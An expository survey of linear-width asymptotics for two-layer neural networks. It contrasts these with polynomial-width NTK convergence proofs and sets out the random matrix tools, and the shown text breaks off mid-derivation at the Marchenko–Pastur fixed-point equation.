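# Linear-width asymptotics for neural networks, and how they differ from polynomial-width analyses

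## Sample size, input dimension and width: which quantities grow, and how fast

Linear-width asymptotics are a method for analysing large neural networks in which the number of training samples n, the number of coordinates in each input d, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer N (the width) go to infinity together, with the ratios n/d and N/d fixed. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, then gives otherwise unavailable exact formulas for quantities such as the error of certain networks on new data. Another large body of theory assumes instead that N exceeds a power of n, such as n². With the usual scaling, a network that wide can fit its training data while its weights stay close to their random starting values. This makes the proofs possible, but it also raises the question of whether they apply to networks used in practice.

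### The network and its training

Most of the exact results concern a network with one hidden layer, which the literature calls a two-layer network:

f(x) = s · Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Each neuron i takes the inner product of the input x with its own weight vector wᵢ and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ, such as tanh or ReLU, which is max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of the N results. If the vectors wᵢ are the rows of an N-by-d matrix W and a is the vector of output weights, the network computes f(x) = s · a·σ(Wx), where the factor s depends only on N. All the weights start out random, usually Gaussian, and are scaled so that wᵢ·x is of order one.

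Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training error, (1/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², on n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. At each step, gradient descent computes the derivative of the training error with respect to every weight and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. Gradient flow is the idealized version with infinitely small steps. Test error is the expected squared error on a fresh input from the same distribution.

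An exact formula for test error needs an assumption about where the labels come from. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) uses the common "student-teacher" set-up, in which the inputs are Gaussian vectors and yⱼ = f\*(xⱼ) + noise for some target function f\*, the teacher. The paper measures test error against f\*. Other papers measure it against a fresh noisy label, which adds the noise variance, a constant that training cannot remove.

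The easiest kind of training, called the random features model, leaves W at its random starting values and fits only the output weights a. Because f is linear in a, this is a linear regression with N unknowns. The standard method is ridge regression, which minimizes the training error plus a penalty λ times the squared length of a. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the exact test error of this model when n, d and N grow in proportion.

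### Two kernels, and features that stay put or move

Two n-by-n matrices carry much of the theory. The conjugate kernel holds the inner products between the hidden layer's outputs on pairs of training samples:

CK(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′).

It governs what happens when only a is trained. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) holds the inner products between the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. For a two-layer network with s = 1/√N and inputs of length about one, the formula in Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, amounts to

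NTK(x, x′) = (x·x′) · (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² σ′(wᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x′) + CK(x, x′),

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. The first term comes from training W and the CK term from training a.

The NTK determines how the errors on the training set change during training. If r is the vector of the n differences yⱼ − f(xⱼ), then gradient flow on half the summed squared error gives dr/dt = −NTK(t)·r. Fan and Wang (2020) point out in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* that this equation holds at every moment, whether or not the NTK is changing. If the NTK stays constant, the part of r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt). Learning is therefore faster along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues, and the training error goes to zero if the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

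In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training lazy when the NTK stays nearly constant. Let θ be the network's weights and θ₀ their initial values. Early in training, any smooth network stays close to its linear approximation around θ₀, f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). If training is lazy, the network is still close to that approximation at the end. When Chizat and colleagues pushed image-recognition networks into this regime, performance got worse, which is one reason to doubt that lazy training explains the success of deep learning.

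Feature learning is training in which the hidden-layer representation σ(Wx) changes in a way that depends on the target function. Researchers disagree on the exact definition. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), they agree only that the hidden activations on a given sample must change from their initial values.

### Four regimes, and why the order of limits matters

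The theory of two-layer networks divides largely by how N compares with n and d.

| Regime | What grows | First-layer weights per sample, Nd/n | What happens to the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | n and d, in proportion; N stays fixed | Stays bounded | A few neurons, which can move a long way |
| Linear width | n, d and N, in proportion | Grows like n | Depends on output scale and learning rate |
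| Polynomial overparameterization | N exceeds a power of n | At least a power of n | Nearly frozen in NTK proofs |
| Infinite width | N alone; n and d stay fixed | Infinite | Frozen or moving, depending on output scale |

The boundaries between these regimes are not always sharp in practice. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, class every network with N far below d as "narrow-width", whether or not N is fixed. Polynomial overparameterization is more an assumption about finite networks than a limit. A typical theorem gives a guarantee for any n, provided N is above some bound. Some analyses combine regimes. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, first send n and d to infinity at fixed N, and then increase N with n/(Nd) constant.

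The order in which the quantities go to infinity matters, even though all of them end up large. Fan and Wang mention an example in which the activation is σ(z) = z, so the hidden layer is linear. If X is the d-by-n matrix of inputs, the conjugate kernel is Xᵀ(WᵀW/N)X. When the weights in W are independent standard Gaussians, each entry of the d-by-d matrix WᵀW/N is an average over N neurons. If N goes to infinity while d stays fixed, this matrix therefore converges to the identity, and the conjugate kernel converges to XᵀX, which does not depend on the random weights.

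When d grows along with N, each entry is still within about 1/√N of its limit, but the errors of the d² entries add up. The average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 is (d+1)/N, which goes to zero if N grows alone but approaches a positive constant if N/d is fixed. With N/d fixed, the matrix therefore stays far from the identity even though each entry approaches the corresponding entry of the identity. Its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the limiting eigenvalue distribution of such matrices. For d = 1000 and N = 1500, they spread from about 0.03 to about 3.3, whereas they would all equal 1 in the infinite-width calculation.

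Sending N to infinity first has a second drawback. Simon and colleagues note that a model with infinitely many parameters can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, so the limit cannot describe how performance improves with model size. A joint limit keeps the ratio of model size to dataset size as an adjustable parameter.

### Width and parameter count

When the width N and input dimension d both grow in proportion to the sample size n, the number of weights is of order n², so a linear-width network is heavily overparameterized and becomes more so as n grows. This is true even when the network has fewer neurons than training samples. Wang and colleagues, for example, run experiments with n = 2000, N = 1500 and d = 1000. The first layer of their network has Nd = 1.5 million weights, or 750 per sample, and the output layer adds only another 1500.

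Whether to compare N or Nd with the sample size n depends on which weights are trained. In the random features model, only the N output weights are trained, and the interpolation threshold, the model size at which the training data can first be fitted exactly, is at N = n, where Mei and Montanari find a peak in test error. With 1500 output weights and 2000 training examples, this network is below the threshold. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied the linear approximation of a network in which only the first layer is trained. They proved that it can fit arbitrary labels once Nd exceeds n by a power of log(Nd). Their simulations with d = 20 suggest that the logarithms are an artefact of the proof, because the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel rises sharply from zero around Nd = n. When the first layer is trained, 1500 neurons are therefore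 hundreds of times more than this network needs to fit its data.

Montanari and Zhong also proved that when Nd is much larger than n, the test error of this linearized model is close to that of the infinite-width kernel. Linear width easily meets that condition, so a linear-width network whose first layer is trained lazily should perform about as well on test data as an infinitely wide one. Finite width therefore matters mainly in the conjugate kernel, or when training is not lazy.

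Linear width gives far fewer first-layer weights per sample than N = n², which in the same example would mean 4 million neurons and 4 billion first-layer weights, or 2 million per sample. It gives far more than the case Montanari and Urbani use to illustrate their results, n/(Nd) = 0.3, which has a little over three first-layer weights per sample.

### The output scale, and why it lets neurons move

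The factor s remains to be chosen. Most of the literature uses either s = 1/√N, the NTK scaling, or s = 1/N, the mean-field scaling. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, write both as α/N, with α = √N for the NTK and α constant for mean-field.

Suppose the output weights are of order one with random signs. At initialization, the N terms in the sum mostly cancel, and their total is of order √N. The initial output is therefore of order one under the NTK scaling (s = 1/√N) and of order 1/√N, or nearly zero, under the mean-field scaling (s = 1/N). During training, the changes in the terms add up because gradient descent moves every neuron in a direction that reduces the error. If each neuron's response to a sample shifts by δ, the output on that sample changes by about sNδ, so fitting a label of order one requires δ to be about 1/(sN). This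 shift is of order one under the mean-field scaling, but under the NTK scaling it is about 1/√N and vanishes as the network widens. Under the mean-field scaling each neuron's gradient is of order 1/N, so the learning rate η must grow in proportion to N for the responses to shift by order one in a fixed number of steps.

Chizat and colleagues defined a quantity that measures how fast the network's gradient changes relative to its error, and training is lazy when this quantity is small. For two-layer networks with large width N and scale s, its expected value is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(sN). Training therefore becomes lazy whenever sN goes to infinity. The borderline is s = 1/N, where the bound stops shrinking as N grows.

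Width alone does not freeze the features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a network of only 200 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, with s = α/N. At α = 30 the weights hardly move as the error falls, whereas at α = 0.1 they grow and cluster around the directions of the three neurons that generated the labels. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified a broad family of scalings with d held fixed and proved that every stable, nontrivial infinite-width limit either learns features or reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. They also showed that the output at initialization must be zero in any limit that learns features. When Moniri and Hassani describe infinite-width features as often "stuck" at initialization, they are describing the NTK scaling.

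The theory of the mean-field scaling does not automatically carry over to linear width. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) treat the neurons as particles and replace their individual positions with a density that evolves according to a differential equation. They assume that training uses each sample only once, and the approximation is good when N is much larger than the number of parameters per neuron, which is at least d. At linear width N/d is constant, so this guarantee does not apply.

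The argument for laziness also weakens at linear width, because it is based on the effect of one sample at a time. If a neuron shifts by 1/√N for each of n samples, in nearly perpendicular directions, it moves about √(n/N) in total, which does not vanish when n and N grow in proportion. Fan and Wang state that both kernels evolve during training in this regime, even under the NTK scaling. Later experiments by Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues barely change when the learning rate is small.

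Training time also matters. In Montanari and Urbani's approximate analysis of mean-field networks, the network learns the relevant direction in a time that does not depend on N, with almost no gap between training and test error. It overfits only after a time of order N, when the test error rises back to that of a fixed kernel.

A paper's scaling depends on the initial size of the output weights as well as the prefactor. Ba and colleagues, for example, write 1/√N in front of the sum but also initialize the output weights at size 1/√N, so their network uses mean-field scaling.

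### The name and the claim

The term "linear-width" comes from Fan and Wang, who used it for networks in which the width of every hidden layer grows linearly with the sample size. Others call this the "proportional limit", but that phrase can also refer to a different limit, in which depth grows in proportion to width while the amount of data stays finite, as in Li's *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*.

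Researchers who study linear width often justify it as the more realistic assumption. Ba and colleagues observe that the width is then not much larger than the training set, whereas NTK analyses often require polynomial overparameterization, which "may be less realistic for practical settings". Moniri and Hassani also call linear width more realistic than narrow networks. Wang and colleagues concede that the regime is "somewhat impractical" and claim only that it is closer to deployed models than infinite width is.

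Ba and colleagues hedge their claim, and they compare the width N with the sample size n. Comparing n with the total number of weights could lead to a different conclusion, because Simon and colleagues note that using computing power most efficiently requires data in proportion to parameters, while at linear width the number of parameters grows like n².

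## Why NTK proofs ask for widths polynomial in the sample size

The NTK analyses that linear-width researchers criticize aim to prove that gradient descent brings the training error to zero. They usually show that the kernel stays close to its initial value, because the error then shrinks exponentially if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive. But the kernel of a finite network changes during training, and the proofs bound this change with a chain of inequalities. The power of the sample size n in the required width comes from these inequalities, several of which are loose.

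### The convergence proof

Many later papers build on the proof in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018). It covers the two-layer ReLU network with s = 1/√N. The output weights are fixed at random to +1 or −1, and gradient flow trains only W, whose entries start as independent standard Gaussians. The proof assumes that the inputs have length one, the labels are bounded, and no two inputs are parallel.

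Because only W is trained, the relevant kernel is the first term of the NTK. The derivative of ReLU is 1 if a neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the kernel entry for samples j and k is

Hⱼₖ(t) = (xⱼ·xₖ) × (the fraction of neurons active on both xⱼ and xₖ at time t).

At infinite width, the initial kernel is a fixed matrix H∞. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives its entries as (xⱼ·xₖ)(π − arccos(xⱼ·xₖ))/(2π). From here on, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, not a ridge penalty, and δ is the allowed failure probability. Du and colleagues prove that λ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. The rest of the proof has six steps.

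**1. The kernel starts near its limit.** If N is at least of order (n²/λ²) log(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least 3λ/4 with probability 1 − δ.

**2. The error decays.** The vector r of training errors obeys dr/dt = −H(t)r, so the derivative of ‖r‖² is −2rᵀH(t)r. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) has stayed above λ/2, this derivative is at most −λ‖r‖², and therefore

‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λt) ‖r(0)‖².

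**3. No neuron moves far.** The velocity of wᵢ is aᵢ/√N times the sum of rⱼxⱼ over the samples on which neuron i is active. Its length is at most (1/√N) Σⱼ|rⱼ|, which is at most √(n/N)·‖r(t)‖. Since ‖r(t)‖ decays at least as fast as e^(−λt/2), integrating over time gives

‖wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√N λ).

Du and colleagues leave out the factor 2, which makes no difference to the powers.

**4. Small movements preserve the eigenvalue.** Suppose every neuron stays within a distance R of its starting point. The inner product wᵢ·xⱼ starts as a standard Gaussian and changes by at most R, so neuron i can switch on or off for sample j only if this product started within R of zero, which has probability less than R. Each kernel entry involves two samples, so it changes by less than 2R on average, and the n² changes add up to less than 2n²R on average. By Markov's inequality, the sum is below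 2n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. No eigenvalue can shift by more than this sum, so the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2 if 2n²R/δ ≤ λ/4, which is equivalent to R ≤ δλ/(8n²).

**5. The two conditions support each other.** Steps 2 and 3 assume that the eigenvalue stays large, and step 4 assumes that the neurons stay close to their starting points. If the bound in step 3 is smaller than the R allowed in step 4, neither condition can fail before the other, so both hold forever. This requires

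2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√N λ) < δλ/(8n²), or N > 256 n⁵ ‖r(0)‖² / (λ⁴δ²).

**6. The initial error is of order √n.** Labels and initial outputs are both of order one, so ‖r(0)‖² is of order n on average, and by Markov's inequality at most of order n/δ with probability 1 − δ. Inserting this gives a width of order

**N ~ n⁶/(λ⁴δ³).**

The same width is enough for gradient descent with a learning rate of order λ/n². Training both layers adds only a logarithmic factor.

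### Which steps are wasteful

Four of the six powers of n come from step 4, because solving for N squares the n² in the bound on R. One comes from the √n in step 3 and one from the initial error.

Step 4 bounds the shift of an eigenvalue by the sum of the changes in all n² entries, which is accurate only if a single entry changes. The Frobenius norm of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is also an upper bound. If every entry changes by about R, this norm is nR instead of n²R, which removes two powers of n from the required width. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this bound to reach a width of n⁴/λ⁴. They also replaced Markov's inequality with a sharper one that uses the independence of the neurons, which makes the width depend on log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ³.

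The Frobenius norm is a loose bound unless the change in the kernel has rank one. Song and Yang reduced the required width to n² by bounding the largest eigenvalue of the change directly, but only for favourable data, such as nearly perpendicular inputs. Step 3 is also loose for such data, because it adds the lengths of the vectors rⱼxⱼ as if they all pointed the same way. If the inputs are perpendicular, the sum of these vectors has length at most ‖r‖, without the factor √n.

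Changing the output scale can also reduce the required width. For a general s, the bound in step 3 becomes 2√n‖r(0)‖/(sNλ), so a larger s means less movement. Raising s from 1/√N to 1 does not help by itself, because the initial output also grows by a factor of √N. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by creating the neurons in pairs with identical weight vectors and opposite output signs, so that the initial output is zero. Training is then lazier, with each neuron moving by at most about n/(Nλ), so a width of order n²/λ² is enough for any inputs with λ > 0. An even larger s would not improve the result, because step 1 needs about n²/λ² neurons regardless of s.

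ReLU is harder to handle because its derivative jumps. When neurons each move by a small distance R, a smooth σ′ changes by order R. With ReLU, σ′ flips between 0 and 1 for a fraction of about R of the neurons, which changes the gradient of the network's output on a sample by about √R, much more than R. For smooth activations, a proof can use the combined movement of all the neurons, which is at most about √(n/λ). A lemma in *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) then bounds the change in the n-by-Nd matrix of gradients by a constant times ‖X‖·√(n/λ)/√N, where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. This change has to stay below about √λ, which gives N of order n‖X‖²/λ².

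In the worst case, all inputs point in nearly the same direction, ‖X‖² is about n, and the required width is n²/λ². Das and Golikov (2019), in *Quadratic Number of Nodes Is Sufficient to Learn a Dataset*, proved this bound up to a logarithm and suspected that their technique could not improve it. If the inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions and n is larger than d, ‖X‖² is about n/d. With λ constant, the required width is then about n²/d. This is the result of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, who showed that training succeeds once the number of weights exceeds n².

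Much of the difficulty comes from training the first layer. Das and Golikov also show that n neurons are enough for any distinct inputs in the random features model.

### The bounds in numbers

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour images, has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3072 values each, so n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The diagonal entries of H∞ are all 1/2, so λ is at most 1/2 and the factor 1/λ⁴ multiplies this by at least 16. Allowing a failure probability of 10% multiplies it by another thousand. The improved bound n⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁸. Even a width of n² would mean 2.5 billion neurons and 7.7 trillion weights in the first layer.

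Networks far smaller than these proofs require are enough in practice. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, note that roughly a million parameters can fit even random labels on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues experimented with 1000 random inputs in 1000 dimensions, for which n⁶ is 10¹⁸. As their proof predicts, wider networks trained faster, their neurons moved less, and a smaller fraction of the neurons switched on or off for a given sample.

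*Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) compares bounds in a way that shows how much they depend on the data. The comparison is for ReLU networks with only the first layer trained, where the inputs are random points on a sphere and n is larger than d. Up to logarithms, the result of Song and Yang requires N above n⁴/d², that of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi requires N above n⁴/d³, and Razborov's theorem requires N above both n and n⁴/d⁴. With the n and d of CIFAR-10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these come to about 660 billion, 220 million and 70,000 neurons. Real images are not random points on a sphere, so the last figure does not apply to CIFAR-10, but it shows that most of the enormous width is needed to allow for badly arranged inputs. When n is proportional to d, Razborov's theorem still requires N to exceed n by logarithmic factors, so it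 does not quite reach linear width.

### Classification needs much less width

Classification with labels +1 and −1 only requires a network to get n signs right, whereas regression requires it to match n real numbers. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, used this difference to prove convergence for ReLU networks whose width grows only as a power of log n. They train with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is small when f(x) has the correct sign and a large magnitude.

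Their assumption is that the infinite-width NTK can separate the two classes with a margin γ. More precisely, there must be a function v that assigns a vector v(w) of length at most one to every possible weight vector w, such that for every training sample

yⱼ · E[ v(w)·xⱼ · 1(w·xⱼ > 0) ] ≥ γ,

where w is a standard Gaussian vector. In a finite network, the average over N neurons replaces the expectation. About (log n)/γ² neurons are enough to make this average accurate for all n samples at once, so n enters only through its logarithm. Other parts of the proof raise the required width to order (log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε))/γ⁸, where ε is the target training loss.

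A polylogarithmic width can still be large. With the theorem's constants, n = 50,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, the width is about 5 × 10⁶/γ⁸, which is always more than a billion neurons because the margin γ cannot exceed 1/2. Munteanu and colleagues later reduced the bound to order (log n)/γ² using their paired neurons.

The margin γ can also depend on n. Ji and Telgarsky show that for random labels γ is at most of order 1/√n, so 1/γ⁸ is at least of order n⁴ and 1/γ² is at least of order n. When the label is instead the exclusive-or of two input coordinates and all the other coordinates are noise, γ is at least of order 1/log n, and the width is polylogarithmic in n. By the bound of Munteanu and colleagues, a network whose width is proportional to n can be trained on any classification task with a margin above a constant times √(log n / n), so the labels need only slightly more structure than random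 ones. Training is still lazy in these results, since each neuron moves by at most order 1/√N.

### Linear and sublinear widths in regression

For deep networks, the early bounds were even larger than n⁶. *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (Gulcu, 2019) lists an earlier result requiring width n²⁴ for ReLU residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Gulcu's own theorem requires width only of order n, but it applies to smooth activations and assumes that the network's n gradient vectors are linearly independent. Bombari and colleagues describe later proofs for deep networks in which only one layer needs about n neurons.

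Bombari and colleagues proved a result for widths below n. In a deep network, two neighbouring hidden layers with √n neurons each have n weights between them, which is about the minimum needed to fit n arbitrary labels. They showed that gradient descent reaches zero training error at these widths, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof requires a smooth activation, inputs drawn at random from a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, and layers that widen by at most a constant factor from one to the next. They also pair the neurons of the last hidden layer and multiply the variance of the output weights by d³n², which favours lazy training much more strongly than the setup of Munteanu and colleagues does.

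The theorem requires the product of the last two hidden widths to be much larger than n(log n)⁸, and the logarithmic factors are large. For n = 50,000, two layers of equal width would each need more than three million neurons, whereas √n is about 224. In the paper's simulations, however, the training loss fell to zero at widths of order √n.

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that about log n neurons are enough for a two-layer network when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, as random inputs are when their dimension d is very high. Such a network has about d log n weights, so it can fit arbitrary labels only if d is at least about n/log n.

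Other recent work still relies on very wide networks. In *benign overfitting*, a network fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) gives an explicit width sufficient for this in ReLU networks with a fixed input dimension. The width includes a term n⁹/r³, where r is a parameter between 4 and n, so the bound is never below order n⁶. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deep ReLU networks learn at the best possible rate, provided the width exceeds a polynomial in n, d and the depth. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) calls the original requirement of n⁶/λ⁴ "substantial overparameterization".

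The table lists the main bounds without constants or logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the main term. The bounds are for squared loss except where logistic loss is noted.

| Date | Source | Sufficient width | Network | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Du and colleagues | n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) | Two-layer, ReLU | No two inputs parallel |
| 2019 or earlier | Listed by Gulcu | n²⁴ | Deep residual, ReLU | Not given in the list |
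| Feb 2019 | Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n²/d | Two-layer, smooth | Inputs well spread, λ constant |
| June 2019 | Song and Yang | n⁴/λ⁴ | Two-layer, ReLU | λ > 0; n² for favourable data |
| Sept 2019 | Ji and Telgarsky | (log n)/γ⁸ | Two-layer, ReLU, logistic loss | Margin γ |
| Nov 2019 | Das and Golikov | n²/λ² | Two-layer, smooth | Distinct inputs |
| Nov 2019 | Gulcu | n | Deep residual, smooth | Linearly independent gradients |
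| June 2022 | Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ² | Two-layer, ReLU | λ > 0, paired neurons |
| June 2022 | Munteanu and colleagues | (log n)/γ² | Two-layer, ReLU, logistic loss | Margin γ, paired neurons |
| 2022 | Bombari and colleagues | √n per layer | Deep, smooth | Random inputs, very large output weights |
| Dec 2022 | Razborov | The larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | Two-layer, ReLU | Random inputs, first layer trained |
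| Feb 2025 | Dana and colleagues | log n | Two-layer, ReLU | Nearly uncorrelated inputs |

### The same assumption in a bound on test error

Zero training error is no guarantee of good predictions. Arora and colleagues extended the analysis to test error, for the same network but with initial weights of a smaller standard deviation κ. For any loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, they proved that the expected loss on new data after training is, with high probability, at most

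√( 2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n )

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λδ))/n). Here y is the vector of training labels. If vⱼ and λⱼ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H∞, then yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is the sum of (vⱼ·y)²/λⱼ. The bound is therefore small when the labels line up with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. On two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Arora and colleagues found that true labels do this much more than random ones. For random labels of ±1 the bound is useless, as it should be: the eigenvalues average 1/2, so yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at least 2n on average and the bound is about 2 or more, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

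The width N does not appear in this formula, but the proof requires N to be large in two places. The first is the total distance the weights W travel, which is √(yᵀH(0)⁻¹y) in the linear approximation. For the real network, Arora and colleagues have to add an error term that has a polynomial in n in its numerator and shrinks only as N^(−1/4).

The proof needs a large width a second time when it goes from the distance the weights travel to a bound on test error. This step bounds the Rademacher complexity of all networks within that distance of the initial weights, which measures how well such networks can match random signs on the training inputs. The neurons that switch on or off contribute a term of 2R²√N/κ, where R is again the largest movement of any single neuron, because about N·R/κ neurons can switch and each changes the output by at most about R/√N. Since R is of order n/(√N λ√δ),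 this term is about n²/(√N λ²δκ). For it to be smaller than 1/√n, N has to exceed n⁵/(λ⁴δ²κ²). The theorem also requires κ to be at most of order λδ/n, which raises the required width to at least order n⁷.

This is only one of the conditions. Arora and colleagues write the full requirement as an unspecified polynomial divided by κ². Song and Yang worked out an exponent for an improved version and got n¹⁴/κ², which is n¹⁶ when κ is of order 1/n.

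The bound also implies that the network can learn y = (β·x)^p when p = 1 or p is even. For these targets, √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) is at most 3p‖β‖^p, so the test loss goes to zero as n grows with β fixed. The guarantee is weaker in high dimensions, because ‖β‖ must be about √d for a linear target to be of order one on typical unit-length inputs, and the guarantee then requires n to be much larger than d.

### Sufficient widths and necessary widths

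All these widths are sufficient conditions, and most apply to nearly arbitrary data. None of the papers shows that a network needs n², let alone n⁶, neurons to train successfully.

The known lower bounds are much smaller. Munteanu and colleagues place n equally spaced points on a circle, give them alternating labels, and project them onto a square. Along the sides of the square, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and each neuron adds at most a few kinks. Fitting any three neighbouring points requires a change of slope, so the width N must be at least of order n. For regression with arbitrary inputs, this leaves a gap between the lower bound of n and the upper bound of n²/λ².

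NTK proofs for classification start by showing that the gradients at initialization can separate the classes. For the dataset on the circle, this separation fails unless the width N is at least of order n log n, so such proofs cannot cover linear width. Gradient descent might still succeed at linear width, since it can move the weights far enough to change the gradients.

For less contrived data, the relevant limit is probably the threshold for fitting arbitrary labels, near Nd = n, which is about 16 neurons for CIFAR-10's sample size and input dimension. Song and Yang pose the open problem of whether gradient descent succeeds once Nd exceeds n by logarithmic factors. Razborov's experiments with synthetic data suggest that it may succeed almost down to Nd = n, at widths where training is no longer lazy and the NTK proofs do not apply.

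## The random matrix tools: eigenvalue laws and replacing the nonlinearity by noise

The NTK proofs give an upper bound on how far a kernel can deviate from its infinite-width limit. Linear-width theory calculates the limiting distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues, including the part of the deviation that remains as width and sample size grow in proportion. The calculation uses the Marchenko–Pastur law (1967) and Gaussian equivalence, a more recent result that a nonlinear hidden layer acts like a linear one plus independent noise.

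### Why a sample covariance matrix misses the true one

Take n independent vectors x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one. Their true covariance matrix is the identity I. The sample covariance matrix is

Ĉ = (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ.

As with the random weights of a linear hidden layer, Ĉ converges to I if n grows alone, but not if d grows in proportion to it. Each eigenvalue of Ĉ is the variance of the samples along some direction, and the largest belongs to the direction in which they vary most. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, so the n samples always vary much more than this along some direction and much less along another. When d exceeds n, the samples span at most n dimensions, so at least d − n eigenvalues are zero.

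Write γ for the ratio d/n (in this section γ is a ratio of dimensions, not a classification margin). According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval between the two edges

E₋ = (1 − √γ)² and E₊ = (1 + √γ)²,

with density √((x − E₋)(E₊ − x)) / (2πγx). If γ is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of all the eigenvalues is zero. With four samples per dimension the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25, and even with a hundred samples per dimension they range from 0.81 to 1.21.

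Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, state the result for any independent coordinates, Gaussian or not, with mean zero, variance one and sufficiently thin tails. They also point out that exact formulas are possible even though the matrix stays random, because a single number computed from the whole matrix averages over so many random entries that it settles to a fixed value. The share of eigenvalues below 1 is one such number.

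### The Stieltjes transform

Random matrix theorists rarely work with the eigenvalue density directly. For an n-by-n symmetric matrix K with eigenvalues κ₁, …, κₙ, they use the Stieltjes transform

m(z) = (1/n) Σⱼ 1/(κⱼ − z) = (1/n) tr (K − zI)⁻¹,

where z is a complex number and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The inverse matrix (K − zI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of K.

To recover the eigenvalues, set z = x + iη with a small positive η. The imaginary part of m(z), divided by π, is then

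(1/n) Σⱼ (1/π) · η / ((κⱼ − x)² + η²).

This is a smoothed histogram in which each eigenvalue contributes a bump of width about η and area 1/n. As η shrinks, it approaches the density of eigenvalues at x. If the transforms of a sequence of matrices converge for every z with positive imaginary part, so do the eigenvalue distributions. Fan and Wang caution that this convergence describes only the bulk, the continuous mass of eigenvalues. A single isolated eigenvalue has weight 1/n and can lie anywhere without affecting the limit.

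The transform is useful because it satisfies an equation that one can derive by leaving out one sample. Suppose the samples have a general covariance matrix C, let Q be the resolvent of Ĉ, and let Q₋ⱼ be the resolvent without sample j. Linear algebra gives the exact identity

Q xⱼ = Q₋ⱼ xⱼ / (1 + h), where h = (1/n) xⱼᵀQ₋ⱼxⱼ.

Since xⱼ is independent of Q₋ⱼ, h is close to its average (1/n) tr(C Q₋ⱼ), which is nearly the same for every sample. The factor 1/(1 + h) therefore reduces every sample's influence by nearly the same amount, and Q behaves like (C/(1 + h) − zI)⁻¹. The trace has d terms of order one, so h is of order d/n. It stays positive in the proportional limit, but if d is fixed it vanishes as n grows, and C/(1 + h) reduces to the true covariance C.

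A little algebra turns the factor 1/(1 + h) into 1 − γ − γz·m(z). If ν is the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of C, taking the trace gives the Marchenko–Pastur fixed-point equation:

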